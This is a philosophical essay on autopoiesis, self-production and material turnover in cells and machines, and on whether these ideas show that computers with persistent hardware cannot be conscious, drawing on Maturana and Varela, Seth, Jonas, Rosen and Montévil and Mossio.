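# Self-production and the replacement of material parts: living cells, persistent hardware and machine consciousness

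## Self-production and the argument against conscious computers

A living cell makes its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, and the membrane that encloses them. This self-production is also called autopoiesis, a term the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. A computer does not make its own chips, which come from a factory and have to be replaced from outside when they fail. Some theorists of consciousness hold that only a system that produces itself can be conscious, and that computers therefore do not qualify, however well they talk or plan. Consciousness here means experience of any kind. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a bat, and there is presumably nothing it is like to be a stone.

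Whether this argument is good depends largely on what self-production requires, which is harder to define than the contrast between cell and chip suggests. Unlike a computer, a cell has matter passing through it, makes its own working parts, and keeps itself going as the kind of thing it is. These features occur together in a cell, so it is easy to start with a premise about one and end with a conclusion about another.

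### What Maturana and Varela meant

In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Randall Beer divides the usual scientific answers to "what is life?" into two kinds. Some are lists of the molecules that living things contain and the reactions these undergo. Others are lists of typical behaviour, such as using and storing energy, keeping internal conditions steady, growing and evolving. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) instead described a class of systems by how its members are organized, and placed living things in that class.

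The fullest statement, in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), rests on a distinction between organization and structure. A system's organization is the set of relations among its components that make it the kind of system it is. Its structure is the actual components and relations that realize that organization at a given time. If you swap a car's steel wheels for aluminium ones, its structure changes, but it is still a car. If you permanently remove every connection between the engine and the wheels, it loses that organization, even if all the metal is still there. Maturana (1978) concludes in *Cognition* that a thing can change its structure a great deal and remain a member of its class, as long as its organization stays the same.

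Maturana and Varela regard living systems as machines, meaning that relations among an organism's parts explain what it does, without any vital force. They define what kind of machine a living system is in one long sentence that needs explaining.

It begins with a network of processes that produce components, where "production" includes transforming and destroying them. In a cell, these processes are chemical reactions. DNA helps specify proteins, many of which are enzymes that help make more proteins, nucleic acids (including DNA), fats and sugars. The small molecules produced by these reactions, called metabolites, affect how fast the various reactions run.

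The components must then, through their interactions, regenerate the network that produced them, which makes production circular. A car factory contains many production processes, but the finished cars do not run the assembly line. In a cell, an enzyme made by protein synthesis speeds up a reaction that supplies material for more protein synthesis. Maturana and Varela stress that these relations of production exist only as processes and vanish if the processes stop. The regeneration must therefore be continuous, and they describe it as an "endless turnover of components".

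Finally, the components must make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by fixing where the network is. A cell does this mainly through its membrane, whose molecules it produces itself. Maturana's 1978 version is easier to follow because it puts the boundary in a separate clause. Maturana and Varela use this requirement to exclude autocatalytic reactions, in which a product speeds up the reaction that yields it. Such a reaction resembles self-production, but it takes place in a container, such as a flask, that the reaction does not produce.

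An autopoietic machine is a kind of homeostatic machine, a machine that holds some variable steady. It maintains its own organization, rather than a temperature or a pressure, by producing its own components. Maturana and Varela hold that a system either has this organization or lacks it, with no intermediate cases.

The definition does not require reproduction or carbon, and it does not rule out artificial life. Maturana and Varela treat reproduction as secondary because something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. A sterile animal such as a mule is still alive. The definition names no materials, and Maturana adds that the components can have any other properties, provided these do not interfere with the network. Maturana and Varela claim that any autopoietic physical system is alive, and they object to people inventing a new requirement each time a synthetic system meets the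 old ones.

### Machines that make something else

Maturana and Varela contrast autopoietic machines with allopoietic ones, which produce something other than themselves. The standard example is a car factory, which produces cars, not factories. This difference affects how each system's boundary is set. On their view, a cell makes its own boundary by producing its membrane, so no observer has to decide where the cell ends. An observer does have to decide where an allopoietic machine ends, by choosing what to count as input and output. Whether a charger is part of a laptop, for example, depends on who is asking and why.

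It also helps to distinguish the flow of matter from the flow of energy, because metabolism involves both. Metabolism is the chemical activity by which an organism obtains energy and builds, breaks down and rebuilds its parts. Material turnover is the replacement over time of a thing's matter or components, by whatever means. A car that has had several sets of tyres and a new gearbox has undergone some turnover, though a garage did the work. Energy throughput is the flow of energy through a system, and it can occur while every component stays in place. A computer takes in a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but its processor remains the same piece of silicon.

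Many of a cell's reactions depend on ATP, its main energy carrier, and a cell without usable energy would soon fall apart. Maturana and Varela accept this but leave energy out of their definition of self-production. They reason that if the components can exist and interact in the right way, the energy needs must already have been met. Supplying ATP is part of how a cell realizes its organization, so it belongs to the cell's structure.

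### Seth's computers and factories

The neuroscientist Anil Seth applies the contrast to computers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published with replies from other researchers. Autopoietic systems, he writes, continually regenerate their own material components through a network of processes that also actively maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Cells are his model case. A factory turns raw materials into a product such as a car, and a computer turns input into output. Both are allopoietic because neither produces itself.

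Seth writes that human-designed systems are "generally" not autopoietic. He qualifies the claim because of synthetic biology, which comes closest to an exception. He thinks that even synthetic biology's systems arguably fall short, because people have so far only modified living cells and have not built them from scratch.

Conventional computing depends on keeping software separable from hardware. The same algorithm should give the same result on a different machine, and it can outlast any machine that runs it. Seth argues that what an autopoietic system is cannot be separated from what it does. A cell's activity, for example, consists largely of producing the cell itself.

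Maturana and Varela's definition refers to components, while Seth refers to *material* components and to a system that regenerates its own "material basis". In a cell, both terms refer to the same molecules. In a running program they might not, since a programmer would call a data structure a component but wouldn't call it material.

Seth's own position is biological naturalism, by which he means that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. John Searle coined the term for a somewhat different view, that conscious states are higher-level properties of lower-level states of the brain. Seth does not claim that bacteria have feelings. He allows that a non-carbon system could be a candidate for consciousness if it were alive in the relevant sense, so he says a conscious AI would have to be a "living" AI. He ties consciousness to life because of how organisms predict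 and regulate their own bodily condition.

### The argument, step by step

These ideas fit together into a short argument:

1. Consciousness requires self-production.
2. Self-production requires a system to rebuild its own physical parts.
3. Computers running software do not rebuild their own physical parts.
4. So computers running software are not conscious.

This reconstruction is blunter than anything Seth commits himself to. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines, and he grants that his case may be wrong in its details or altogether. The blunt version is still useful because its conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

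Premise 1 makes self-production necessary for consciousness but leaves open whether it is sufficient. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) attribute to the philosopher Evan Thompson the converse claim, that the self-producing character of life implies consciousness. Someone could accept that everything self-producing is conscious and still think that some computers are conscious too, for an unrelated reason. Excluding computers requires the claim that consciousness arises *only* in living things, which Campero and colleagues also attribute to the enactivists, who explain mind through an organism's active dealings with its environment.

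The conclusion is also limited to computers that run software on persistent hardware, meaning physical parts that stay in place while programs run and that outside makers build and replace. The argument would not apply to an artificial system that produced itself.

People reject different premises of the argument. Computational functionalists reject premise 1 because they hold that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness, so a system that performed the right ones would be conscious whether or not it made its own parts. Integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system, gives another ground for rejecting premise 1, since it gives life no special role. Yet Seth observes that the theory also implies that conventional AI is not on a path to consciousness. So one can reject premise 1 and still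 reach much the same conclusion about today's machines.

Premise 2 will look wrong to anyone who thinks that self-production is a matter of organization, which software might conceivably have. Someone impressed by programs that rebuild their own components, or by robots that swap or make parts, would challenge premise 3. Seth allows that robots could have a real, non-biological kind of self-regulation, but he denies that it would be autopoiesis.

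Not all writers sympathetic to the biological view draw the strong conclusion. Campero and colleagues grade fourteen challenges to digital consciousness by how much each would prove if it succeeded. They place Seth's among those that would make consciousness in digital systems improbable but not impossible. They grade the enactivist appeal to self-production as weaker still, because it challenges the idea that computation is what makes a system conscious but does not necessarily rule out a conscious digital system. Steps 1 to 4 make a stronger claim than either, since they imply that no computer that fits premise 3 is conscious.

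### What "rebuild its own physical parts" could mean

Premise 2 is the most open to interpretation. It could mean any of at least three requirements, and the tests for meeting them are quite different.

Self-production could mean that a system must keep replacing the matter it is made of. On this reading, a system whose atoms all stayed in place would not qualify, however sophisticated its internal organization. The phrase about endless turnover suggests this reading, as does a remark by Maturana and Varela that an organization can stay constant by being static, by keeping its components constant, or by keeping certain relations constant while the components change. They put autopoietic machines in the last group. Turnover could not be the only requirement, because then fitting the car with a new gearbox would bring it closer to being self-producing.

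It could instead mean that the system must make its own working parts. The raw material can come from outside, and in practice it has to, since no organism makes its own atoms. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, point to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described organisms as closed to efficient causation and open to material causation. That is, whatever makes the parts is inside the system, while the material comes from its surroundings. How long a part lasts is a separate matter. If a cell built a component once and never had to replace it, that component would meet this requirement but not the one about changing matter.

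It could also mean only that the system must maintain its organization. Making new parts would be one way to do that, but a system might also keep the relevant relations going by rerouting its work around a dead component. This reading has roots in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, held that the material of a machine was irrelevant for his purposes, and Tom Froese and John Stewart have interpreted autopoiesis along his lines. Bich and Arnellos object that Ashby was describing fixed components that change their states, while Maturana and Varela were describing components that the system itself produces and transforms. If Froese and Stewart are right, though, the words "physical parts" in premise 2 add nothing to the argument, and a defender would need another reason to appeal to hardware.

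Premises 2 and 3 must use the same reading of self-production. If premise 2 requires only that a system maintain its organization, premise 3 cannot exclude computers for not manufacturing chips.

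## Whether the matter must change or only the organization must last

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave the fullest argument that a living thing has to keep changing its matter, and later writers on autopoiesis drew on it heavily. According to Hverven and Netland's *Projection or encounter?* (2021), Varela himself, writing with Andreas Weber in 2002, held that Jonas's account of metabolism connects directly to autopoiesis. If Jonas's account holds for self-producing things in general, a computer doesn't count as self-producing, simply because its silicon stays in place.

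### Jonas on engines and organisms

Jonas starts with lifeless things. A stone is the same stone as yesterday because it consists of the same mineral grains, and it does nothing to bring this about. An engine is a slightly harder case because matter flows through it, entering as petrol and leaving as exhaust. But none of the petrol becomes part of the engine, so we can still identify the engine with a particular collection of metal.

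An organism also takes in fuel and gives off waste, but for Jonas the difference is that some of what it takes in becomes the organism. Food turns into muscle, membrane and the enzymes that will digest the next meal, so there is no fixed machine for the food to pass through. The organism both carries out its metabolism and results from it. In his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of the enactive approach to mind, lists the connection between what an organism does and what it is among the things that need clarifying.

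Jonas adds that an organism can exist only "by not remaining the same matter", whereas a stone can last indefinitely without exchanging matter. He concludes that because the organism remains while its matter changes, its identity over time can't be the identity of its matter. He had held a version of this view since at least 1944. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, addressed to his wife, he describes life as an organizing form that has itself as its goal and stays independent of matter to the degree that its matter keeps changing.

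Jonas thinks that keeping its form is not enough to make something an organism, because waves and flames keep their form too. An organism also has an inner identity, in his view, a self that actively keeps itself going and to which its own survival matters. He differs here from Maturana and Varela. Hverven and Netland point out that their original theory explicitly did without purposes.

The argument is mostly convincing as a description of organisms, though Jonas allowed exceptions. In a brief appendix he claimed that metabolism does not reach DNA or the nerve cells of higher animals, so their matter stays the same. Dheur and Saupe dispute these exceptions in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* and argue that giving them up agrees fully with his general line of thought. Whoever is right about the biology, Jonas evidently believed that an organism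 could keep some of its matter for life and still exist in the way he described.

The step from "organisms exist by replacing their matter" to "anything that produces itself must do so" is harder to justify. Suppose that shipwrights had only ever built with wood. One of them might notice that planks rot and that every old ship has had new ones, and conclude that a ship can last only if its timber is replaced. This would be true of every ship he had seen but not of ships in general, because the need for new planks comes from the wood, not from what a ship must do to float. Organisms may likewise have to replace their matter because proteins and membranes are fragile. Jonas would need to show that self-production itself requires replacement, whatever the material.

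Jonas's conclusion about identity can't show that an organism's matter must change. If an organism stays the same organism because its form persists, then neither replacing its matter nor keeping it would do it harm. The less an organism's identity depends on its matter, the odder it is to insist on replacing it. Jonas could answer that a form is independent of matter only if it actually moves from one batch to the next, and his letter to his wife suggests this view. But just as a swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim, a form could be able to survive the replacement of its matter even if that never happens.

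Jonas also argues from need. An organism has to find fresh matter, so it must favour some things in its surroundings, avoid others and direct itself towards what it lacks. He takes this as a sign that the organism is concerned with its own continuation. Even if he is right, the turnover of matter is only one source of need. A machine made of everlasting parts could still run out of power. According to Hverven and Netland, Di Paolo also argued in 2005 that self-production does not imply concern without adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is drifting towards breakdown and act to counter it.

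### Which properties of the parts matter

Maturana and Varela sometimes write as though it hardly matters what a living system is made of. They say that properties of a component that play no part in its interactions with the others "are irrelevant and can be any". If a chemist replaced one of a cell's enzymes with a different molecule that sped up the same reactions, and that the cell could make and break down in the same way, the cell's organization would be unchanged.

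Bich and Arnellos explain that autopoiesis belongs to a tradition that resisted molecular biologists' tendency to identify life with one kind of component, the nucleic acids. Maturana called such explanations vitalistic, a term he applied to any explanation that attributes the distinctive properties of a living system to one of its parts and so makes the relations among the parts superfluous.

The word "irrelevant" came from Ashby, whom Varela and Maturana cited in 1972, and Froese and Stewart (2010) emphasize this debt in *Life After Ashby*. According to Bich and Arnellos, Froese and Stewart argue that autopoiesis shares Ashby's basic assumptions, including that a system is stable by default and changes only when something outside disturbs it. Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built to show how a system could regain its balance, behaved in this way. It settled after each disturbance and stayed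 still until the next one, and his fellow cyberneticist Grey Walter nicknamed it the sleeping machine.

Ashby's idea of organization fits into a line of mathematics. Let S be the set of states that a machine can be in, and let f be the rule that takes each state to the next one:

f : S → S

Ashby identified the machine's organization with f, the rule that takes each state to the next. For example, f takes a heater with a thermostat from "cold room, heater off" to "cold room, heater on". You could build the heater from many different materials, or keep the same parts in it for fifty years, and f would be the same. But f doesn't describe how the heater came to exist. A defender of Ashby could enlarge S, the set of states, to include every possible arrangement of molecules, so that making an enzyme would be one more change of state. The rule would still not distinguish acts of production from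 other changes of state, and the definition of autopoiesis depends on that distinction.

If Ashby's notion of organization is right, a system can keep its organization without ever taking in new matter. Froese and Stewart don't thereby support the idea of living computers, though. They offer their interpretation as part of an argument that the original theory of autopoiesis leaves too much out. They report a growing consensus that autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela first conceived it, is necessary for life but not sufficient, and they add that it also fails to capture what enactivists want to say about experience.

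Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), reaches a similar reading and accepts it much more readily. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who doubts that consciousness requires self-production, calls autopoiesis "a high-level, functional concept" and finds nothing in it that requires a biological substrate in the ordinary sense. He cites another sentence from the same page of Maturana and Varela, where they write that a machine's organization specifies the relations its components must generate, not the properties of those components. He also sees no clear reason why a system must regenerate its parts continuously rather than occasionally, as needed.

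Schwitzgebel is right that self-production is a functional concept, but that doesn't settle whether the matter has to change. Digestion is also a functional concept, and although cows and spiders digest food with very different organs, both have to break it down. Similarly, a definition of self-production can require materials to change in certain ways without specifying what the materials are.

### Parts that can make and unmake one another

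Bich and Arnellos make this point against Froese and Stewart. They agree that different kinds of components could realize an autopoietic organization, but deny that just any kind could. The components would have to behave towards one another as molecules do, combining into new components, turning into others and breaking down again. They need not be carbon-based, and Bich and Arnellos consider their view compatible with artificial life, synthetic biology and the search for life on other planets. Steel gears would not qualify because, although they can turn one another, their turning doesn't make new gears or use existing ones as raw material.

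They think that the psychologist Jean Piaget, who also wrote about biology, is a better guide to autopoiesis than Ashby. Piaget represented an organism as a cycle:

(A × A′) → (B × B′) → (C × C′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

A, B, C and so on stand for elements of the organism, and A′, B′ and C′ stand for what those elements need from the surroundings to last. Each × is an interaction between an element and its supplies, and each arrow leads to the result. The cycle is closed because the last interaction produces the first element again, but it is also open because something enters from outside at every step. Ashby's f takes a machine from one state to another, whereas Piaget's arrows lead to the rebuilding of the organism's elements.

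The same difference separates two meanings of "closure" that, according to Bich and Arnellos, people often confuse. A system has operational closure if the results of its operations stay within it. Ashby's linked homeostats could have this, and so could a nervous system in which neurons act on other neurons without making them. Organizational closure is more demanding because it requires processes within the system to produce every component.

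Bich and Arnellos also claim that self-producing systems are intrinsically unstable, meaning that their structure keeps changing even when nothing disturbs them, while their organization stays the same. A cell's molecules are constantly liable to decay, and the cell's own reactions consume some of them to build others or to release energy. So a cell has to work to stay as it is, even in perfectly steady surroundings. A crystal doesn't, because its components become static once it has formed. Bich and Arnellos quote a member of Piaget's school who described the apparent balance of a living thing as the effect of many imbalances that compensate for one another.

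The embryologist Paul Weiss expressed the contrast between a steady whole and unsteady parts as an inequality:

V_S ≪ V_A + V_B + V_C + … + V_N

V_S is the variance of the features of the whole, or roughly how much they fluctuate, and the other terms are the variances of its parts. For Weiss, a collection of parts is a system if the variance of the whole is much less than the sum of the variances of the parts. This can't be true if the parts never vary, since the right-hand side would then be zero. But a part can vary without being replaced. For example, a neuron remains the same neuron as its firing rate changes. Weiss's inequality therefore supports the idea that a living whole has parts that vary, which is weaker than the idea that it must keep replacing them.

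Maturana and Varela's text mostly supports Bich and Arnellos's interpretation. It distinguishes between ways in which an organization can stay constant. A stone arch is static and a clock keeps the same wheels, but the components of an autopoietic machine are "in continuous flux or change". Froese and Stewart think this passage conflicts with the theory's debt to Ashby. Bich and Arnellos reply that it does so only if one has already read Ashby's framework into the theory.

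In an earlier formulation, from 1970, Maturana described a living system's components as those whose "synthesis or maintenance" is secured by its circular organization. The "or" would seem to admit a part that the system protected but never remade. The later definition requires continuous regeneration of the network and does not offer maintenance as an alternative.

Even if Bich and Arnellos are right about the text, it doesn't follow that every self-producing system must be unstable in their sense. Self-production implies that components can build and transform one another, but it doesn't obviously imply that finished components decay. The two liquids in epoxy glue react when they meet, set hard and then stay much the same for years. A self-producing system could conceivably make its parts out of a similar material.

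Bich and Arnellos write that components made in one phase serve as substrates or operators in a later one. A substrate is material that a process uses up, as protein synthesis uses up amino acids. An operator carries out the process without being used up, as an enzyme does. Fresh substrates must arrive for as long as production continues, but operators need replacing only if they wear out, and how soon they do depends on what they are made of. So some matter must pass through any system that is still making things, though the system could in principle keep its operators. Theorists who define life by a closure of constraints emphasize this difference between how long substrates and operators last.

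Bich and Arnellos also hold that the definition of autopoiesis already covers what Di Paolo calls precariousness. In 2009, Di Paolo defined circumstances as precarious if a system's component processes would tend to run down or stop without the system's organization, "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". For example, if the copying of DNA were cut off from the rest of the cell's activity but kept at the same temperature and in the same salty water, it would soon stop, because nothing would be supplying it with energy or the building blocks of new DNA. By contrast, a clock on a shelf would keep ticking if you took away all the other clocks.

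Di Paolo's definition of "precarious" concerns processes, not whether the materials are perishable. An indestructible enzyme would still stop copying DNA once the building blocks ran out. A system could therefore be fully precarious even if none of its working parts ever decayed.

### Flames, whirlpools and repaired ships

Turnover is not enough for self-production, whether or not self-production requires it. The whirlpool above a bath drain keeps its shape for minutes while the water in it changes every few seconds, but it makes neither the water nor the bath and drain on which its shape depends. Whirlpools are dissipative structures, patterns that last only while matter and energy flow through them. Bich and Arnellos describe the components of such structures as merely in motion and caught up in a pattern. A cell's own processes, by contrast, make its components and then use them.

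That description fits a whirlpool better than a flame. The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, releasing heat that melts more wax. The burning also produces short-lived, highly reactive molecular fragments that set off further burning. So a flame transforms matter, and some of the products help keep it burning.

The flame doesn't make the wax or the wick, and it uses up both. It also doesn't build anything like a membrane around itself. Its edge lies wherever the vapour meets enough oxygen to burn. It fails Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis for much the same reason as an autocatalytic reaction in a flask. Flames are harder to exclude if the definition doesn't require a self-made boundary.

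Some enactivists are cautious about flames. Hverven and Netland cite Di Paolo and colleagues, who consider it an open question whether flames and tornadoes are self-maintaining individuals in a basic sense, and who see no evidence so far that these structures can adaptively regulate their interactions with their surroundings. A flame that is running out of wax does nothing to get more, whereas a bacterium can swim towards sugar.

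The Ship of Theseus is a case of material turnover without self-production. According to the ancient biographer Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of the hero Theseus by replacing its old planks with sound timber as they rotted, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. If it was, then its identity was not the identity of its matter, which is what Jonas concluded about organisms. His conclusion therefore can't be what sets organisms apart, since it would be equally true of the ship. If the Athenians instead ended up with a new ship, that ship did not produce itself either, because carpenters did all the work.

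Jonas would no doubt agree that a repaired ship differs from an organism because carpenters replace its parts, since he regards metabolism as the organism's own activity. But then this activity, rather than the change of matter, distinguishes the organism from the ship, since the matter of both changes.

### A system that makes itself once

Could there be self-production without any turnover? Imagine a small assembling machine that lands on a plain full of ore. It refines the ore and builds itself a casing, legs, solar panels and a better assembler, which replaces the original. Eventually it has made all its parts, from a material that lasts a thousand years, so it stops building and spends its time walking about and recharging in the sun. Has it stopped producing itself?

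Maturana and Varela's definition implies that a machine that builds itself is a candidate for autopoiesis only during its construction. Relations of production vanish when the processes stop, so the machine ceases to be a candidate once its last part is installed, even if nothing has broken. The finished machine resembles a clock, whose organization stays constant because its components do.

Organizational closure, as Bich and Arnellos explain it, would on its own give the opposite answer. Every part of the machine was produced by a process within the system, and that will still be true in five hundred years. Bich and Arnellos would still exclude the machine, because they also require components that keep degrading and regenerating. But the example shows that this further requirement does not follow from components originating inside the system.

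Origin is in any case a poor test of whether a system produces itself. Maturana and Varela clearly use "self-producing" to describe something a system does, not how it came about, as "home-made" would. If a factory made an exact duplicate of the finished machine, the two would work in the same way and neither would be making any parts. Whatever their pasts, either both would now be producing themselves or neither would.

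It is less obvious whether a machine counts as producing itself if it keeps its assembler and could rebuild any of its parts, but nothing breaks for centuries. One could argue that it does, as a fire brigade is still a fire brigade between fires. Schwitzgebel suggests that replacing parts as needed is good enough, and one could extend this to a machine that has not yet needed any replacements. But being ready to produce parts is not the same as producing them.

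Frozen human embryos are a comparable case. Their chemistry has all but stopped, yet some grow into healthy children when clinics thaw them years later. Maturana and Varela allow no intermediate cases, so a strict reading of their definition implies that an embryo is not autopoietic while frozen, and so not alive. Many people would find that hard to accept, because the embryo can resume its development. If they think that an embryo's capacity to resume production is enough, they have a reason to say the same about the idle machine.

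A system can also produce itself without replacing any of its working parts, by growing. Suppose that the machine keeps building, its parts never wear out, and each new part helps to make more parts. It would produce itself as it grew, until it eventually ran out of ore or room. It could also be precarious, if each of its building processes would stop without the others.

Jonas, like Maturana and Varela, could rightly point out that this machine still takes in matter and transforms it. If the refined metal in its hoppers counts as a component, the machine even has some turnover. But its legs, casing and assemblers would stay in place. So self-production, understood as a present activity, requires a continuing supply of material, but a system need not replace its existing working parts. Keeping the same silicon therefore doesn't disqualify a computer, and if a computer fails to produce itself,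 it must be because it doesn't make its own parts.

The table sorts the examples by whether their matter or parts get replaced and by whether they produce themselves.

| | Produces itself | Does not produce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Matter or parts get replaced | A living cell, which makes its own enzymes and membrane as its molecules come and go | A whirlpool, which water merely passes through; the Ship of Theseus, which carpenters repair; a candle flame, if self-production requires a self-made boundary |
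| Working parts stay in place | No known example. A durable machine that kept growing would belong here, as would an idle one if the capacity to rebuild is enough | A stone; an engine, whose metal stays while fuel passes through; the durable machine, once it has finished building and can no longer rebuild |

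## Making parts on one timescale and relying on them on another

An enzyme is not changed by the reaction it speeds up, but every enzyme eventually breaks down, so something has to make the next one. In 1958 Robert Rosen began to build a theory of organisms around the question of where a system's working parts come from. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio later added an account of how long those parts have to last. Neither theory treats the flow of matter as valuable in itself.

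### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen relied on Aristotle's distinction between a thing's material cause, which is what goes into it, and its efficient cause, which is what makes it. For a loaf of bread, the dough is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) illustrates Rosen's theory with the first steps in the breakdown of sugar. The enzyme hexokinase transfers a phosphate group from ATP to glucose, and another enzyme rearranges the result. Glucose and ATP are material causes, and the enzymes are efficient causes.

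Rosen called each such enzyme a metabolic component, or M. Every M eventually wears out, so to keep going, a cell needs a subsystem, R, that makes more of it and maintains its concentration. R stands for "repair", which is slightly misleading because an R repairs the metabolism by supplying new enzymes, not by mending damaged ones.

The Rs wear out too. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, describe the regress that threatens. If one catalyst turns A into B, another must make that catalyst, yet another must make the maker, and so on for ever. Rosen's way out was to show that a system could, in some circumstances, renew its Rs from what it already contained. He eventually expressed this with three maps:

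f : A → B

Φ : B → H(A, B)

β : H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

A is the set of possible raw materials and B is the set of possible products. The map f is the whole metabolism, with all the enzymes acting together. H(A, B) is the set of maps from A to B, or all possible metabolisms. Repair is Φ, which uses the products b to yield the metabolism, so that Φ(b) = f. Replication is β, which uses the metabolism to yield the repair map, so that β(f) = Φ. The system itself has to produce Rosen's f, unlike Ashby's.

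Rosen avoided the need for a separate maker of β by identifying β with b, the products of metabolism. Although b is a collection of molecules, it can stand in for a map if it determines one. Each possible repair map, applied to the same b, yields a metabolism. If no two repair maps yield the same metabolism, we can work backwards from f to the Φ that produced it. This backward step is β, and b determines it.

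This condition is hard to meet. Suppose B had two members and there were three possible metabolisms. There would be nine possible repair maps, because each member of B could go to any of the three metabolisms. But applying a map to a single b can give only three results, so you couldn't tell from the result which of the nine maps had produced it. The condition could hold only if most of the maps were ruled out. Letelier and colleagues call the proof delicate for this reason, and say that the condition it needs seldom holds. Rosen therefore showed that the loop can close, but not that it closes wherever there is metabolism and repair.

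When the loop does close, the system is closed to efficient causation, meaning that whatever makes things inside it is also made inside it. Rosen claimed that a material system is an organism if and only if it meets this condition. Letelier and colleagues contrast organisms with artefacts, whose components, such as wooden handles, transistors or lines of code, all have outside makers.

They also point out that Rosen's theory, like Maturana and Varela's, leaves time out. Real cells need repair because enzymes wear out, but closure to efficient causation sets no minimum rate of replacement. The equation Φ(b) = f would hold whether a cell rebuilt its enzymes every hour or once a century.

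### How Rosen's systems relate to autopoietic ones

Letelier and colleagues argue that every autopoietic system is a metabolism-repair system, but not every metabolism-repair system is autopoietic. In an autopoietic system, components from elsewhere in the network bring about every process. A metabolism-repair system has the same circular production, but Rosen's maps don't require it to form a boundary. A purely mathematical structure could satisfy them, though it would have no boundary and would not be alive. Letelier and colleagues suggest that every metabolism-repair system made of molecules may also be autopoietic, because perhaps no chemical system could sustain circular production without enclosing itself.

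Their argument is closer to a translation between two vocabularies than to a proof, since Maturana and Varela never stated their definition mathematically. But the translation is plausible, and it suggests that the two theories share a core of circular production, with the boundary as an extra requirement.

Letelier and colleagues also conclude that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate an autopoietic system. This follows if all autopoietic systems are metabolism-repair systems and, as Rosen claimed, no Turing machine can simulate a metabolism-repair system. They rely on Rosen for the second premise, so their conclusion is only as well supported as his claim. Rubin and colleagues defend a more cautious version, on which programs can simulate living things in some respects but no algorithm fully captures how living things produce the conditions of their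 own existence. Neither version shows that a machine couldn't make its own parts, since a robot that built its own processors would be making them, not simulating their manufacture.

### What makes something a constraint

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, agree with Rosen that organisms are closed at the level of efficient causes. But they argue that he was too abstract, because a biologist needs some way to tell which things in a real cell are the efficient causes. They propose that these are constraints. A sloping plank, for example, is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it, because the plank guides the ball and the rolling doesn't change the plank.

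Let A → B be a process in which A becomes B. Something, C, is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. C makes a difference to what happens to B at timescale τ.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process at timescale τ.

Blood vessels meet both conditions for the movement of oxygen. They bring oxygen, which would otherwise only diffuse, close to every cell, and they keep their shape while it travels. An enzyme also meets the conditions because it speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end. Without the enzyme, the reaction would often still be possible but might take centuries.

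The timescale is the characteristic time of the process, which need not be how long the process goes on. A bacterium with a steady supply of lactose could digest it indefinitely, but the relevant timescale for its lactose-digesting enzyme is the time it takes to digest a given quantity. The enzyme is a constraint only at intermediate timescales, because over shorter periods it changes as it binds to other molecules, and may gain or lose electrons, before recovering its original form, and over much longer ones it falls apart.

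One constraint depends on a second if the second acts on a process that produces the features the first needs to function. For example, ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, assemble enzymes from amino acids in the order specified by messenger RNA. Assembly uses up the amino acids but not the ribosome or the messenger RNA, so the ribosome and the messenger RNA are both constraints on assembly, and the enzyme depends on both.

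The dependence is direct if no later process in making the enzyme contributes to the same feature. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein a cell makes. It affects the copies' final shape only indirectly, because other proteins help shape them afterwards.

Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other. They also require that the set can't be split into two separate closed sets, so two unrelated bacteria don't count as one system. Constraints outside the set can still affect it. For example, a rock can help a barnacle survive by sheltering it from the waves, though the barnacle doesn't make the rock.

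### One enzyme over ten milliseconds and over a week

Suppose that an enzyme carries out 100 reactions a second, so that each takes ten milliseconds. For its lifetime we can borrow a rough figure from *The ETFL formulation allows multi-omics integration in thermodynamics-compliant metabolism and expression models*, a paper on modelling metabolism, which assumes that proteins have a half-life of 20 hours. This means that half of the copies in a cell now will be gone in 20 hours' time. The rate of loss is

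k = ln 2 ÷ 20 hours ≈ 0.035 per hour

At this rate, the chance that a given copy breaks down during a given reaction is about one in ten million, so anyone studying the reaction can safely treat the enzyme as permanent. But only about three in every thousand copies last a week. A cell that isn't growing and needs a steady 1,000 copies has to make about 35 an hour, or roughly 5,800 a week.

A ribosome builds the enzyme. If it joins ten amino acids a second and the enzyme is 300 amino acids long, each copy takes 30 seconds. During that time the ribosome is the constraint and the enzyme is the product. But the ribosome is made of protein and RNA, and it also breaks down eventually. Another enzyme, RNA polymerase, builds the ribosome's RNA, and ribosomes build RNA polymerase. If the original enzyme helps make the building blocks of RNA, it contributes indirectly to new ribosomes, so it belongs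 to the closed set too.

In this example, making the enzyme takes much longer than the enzyme takes to do its job once. Montévil and Mossio mention an enzyme for which the reverse is true. Alkaline phosphatase acts on the mineralization of bone, which is much slower than the production of the enzyme. Individual copies can be replaced while the bone hardens, as long as the population stays fairly steady.

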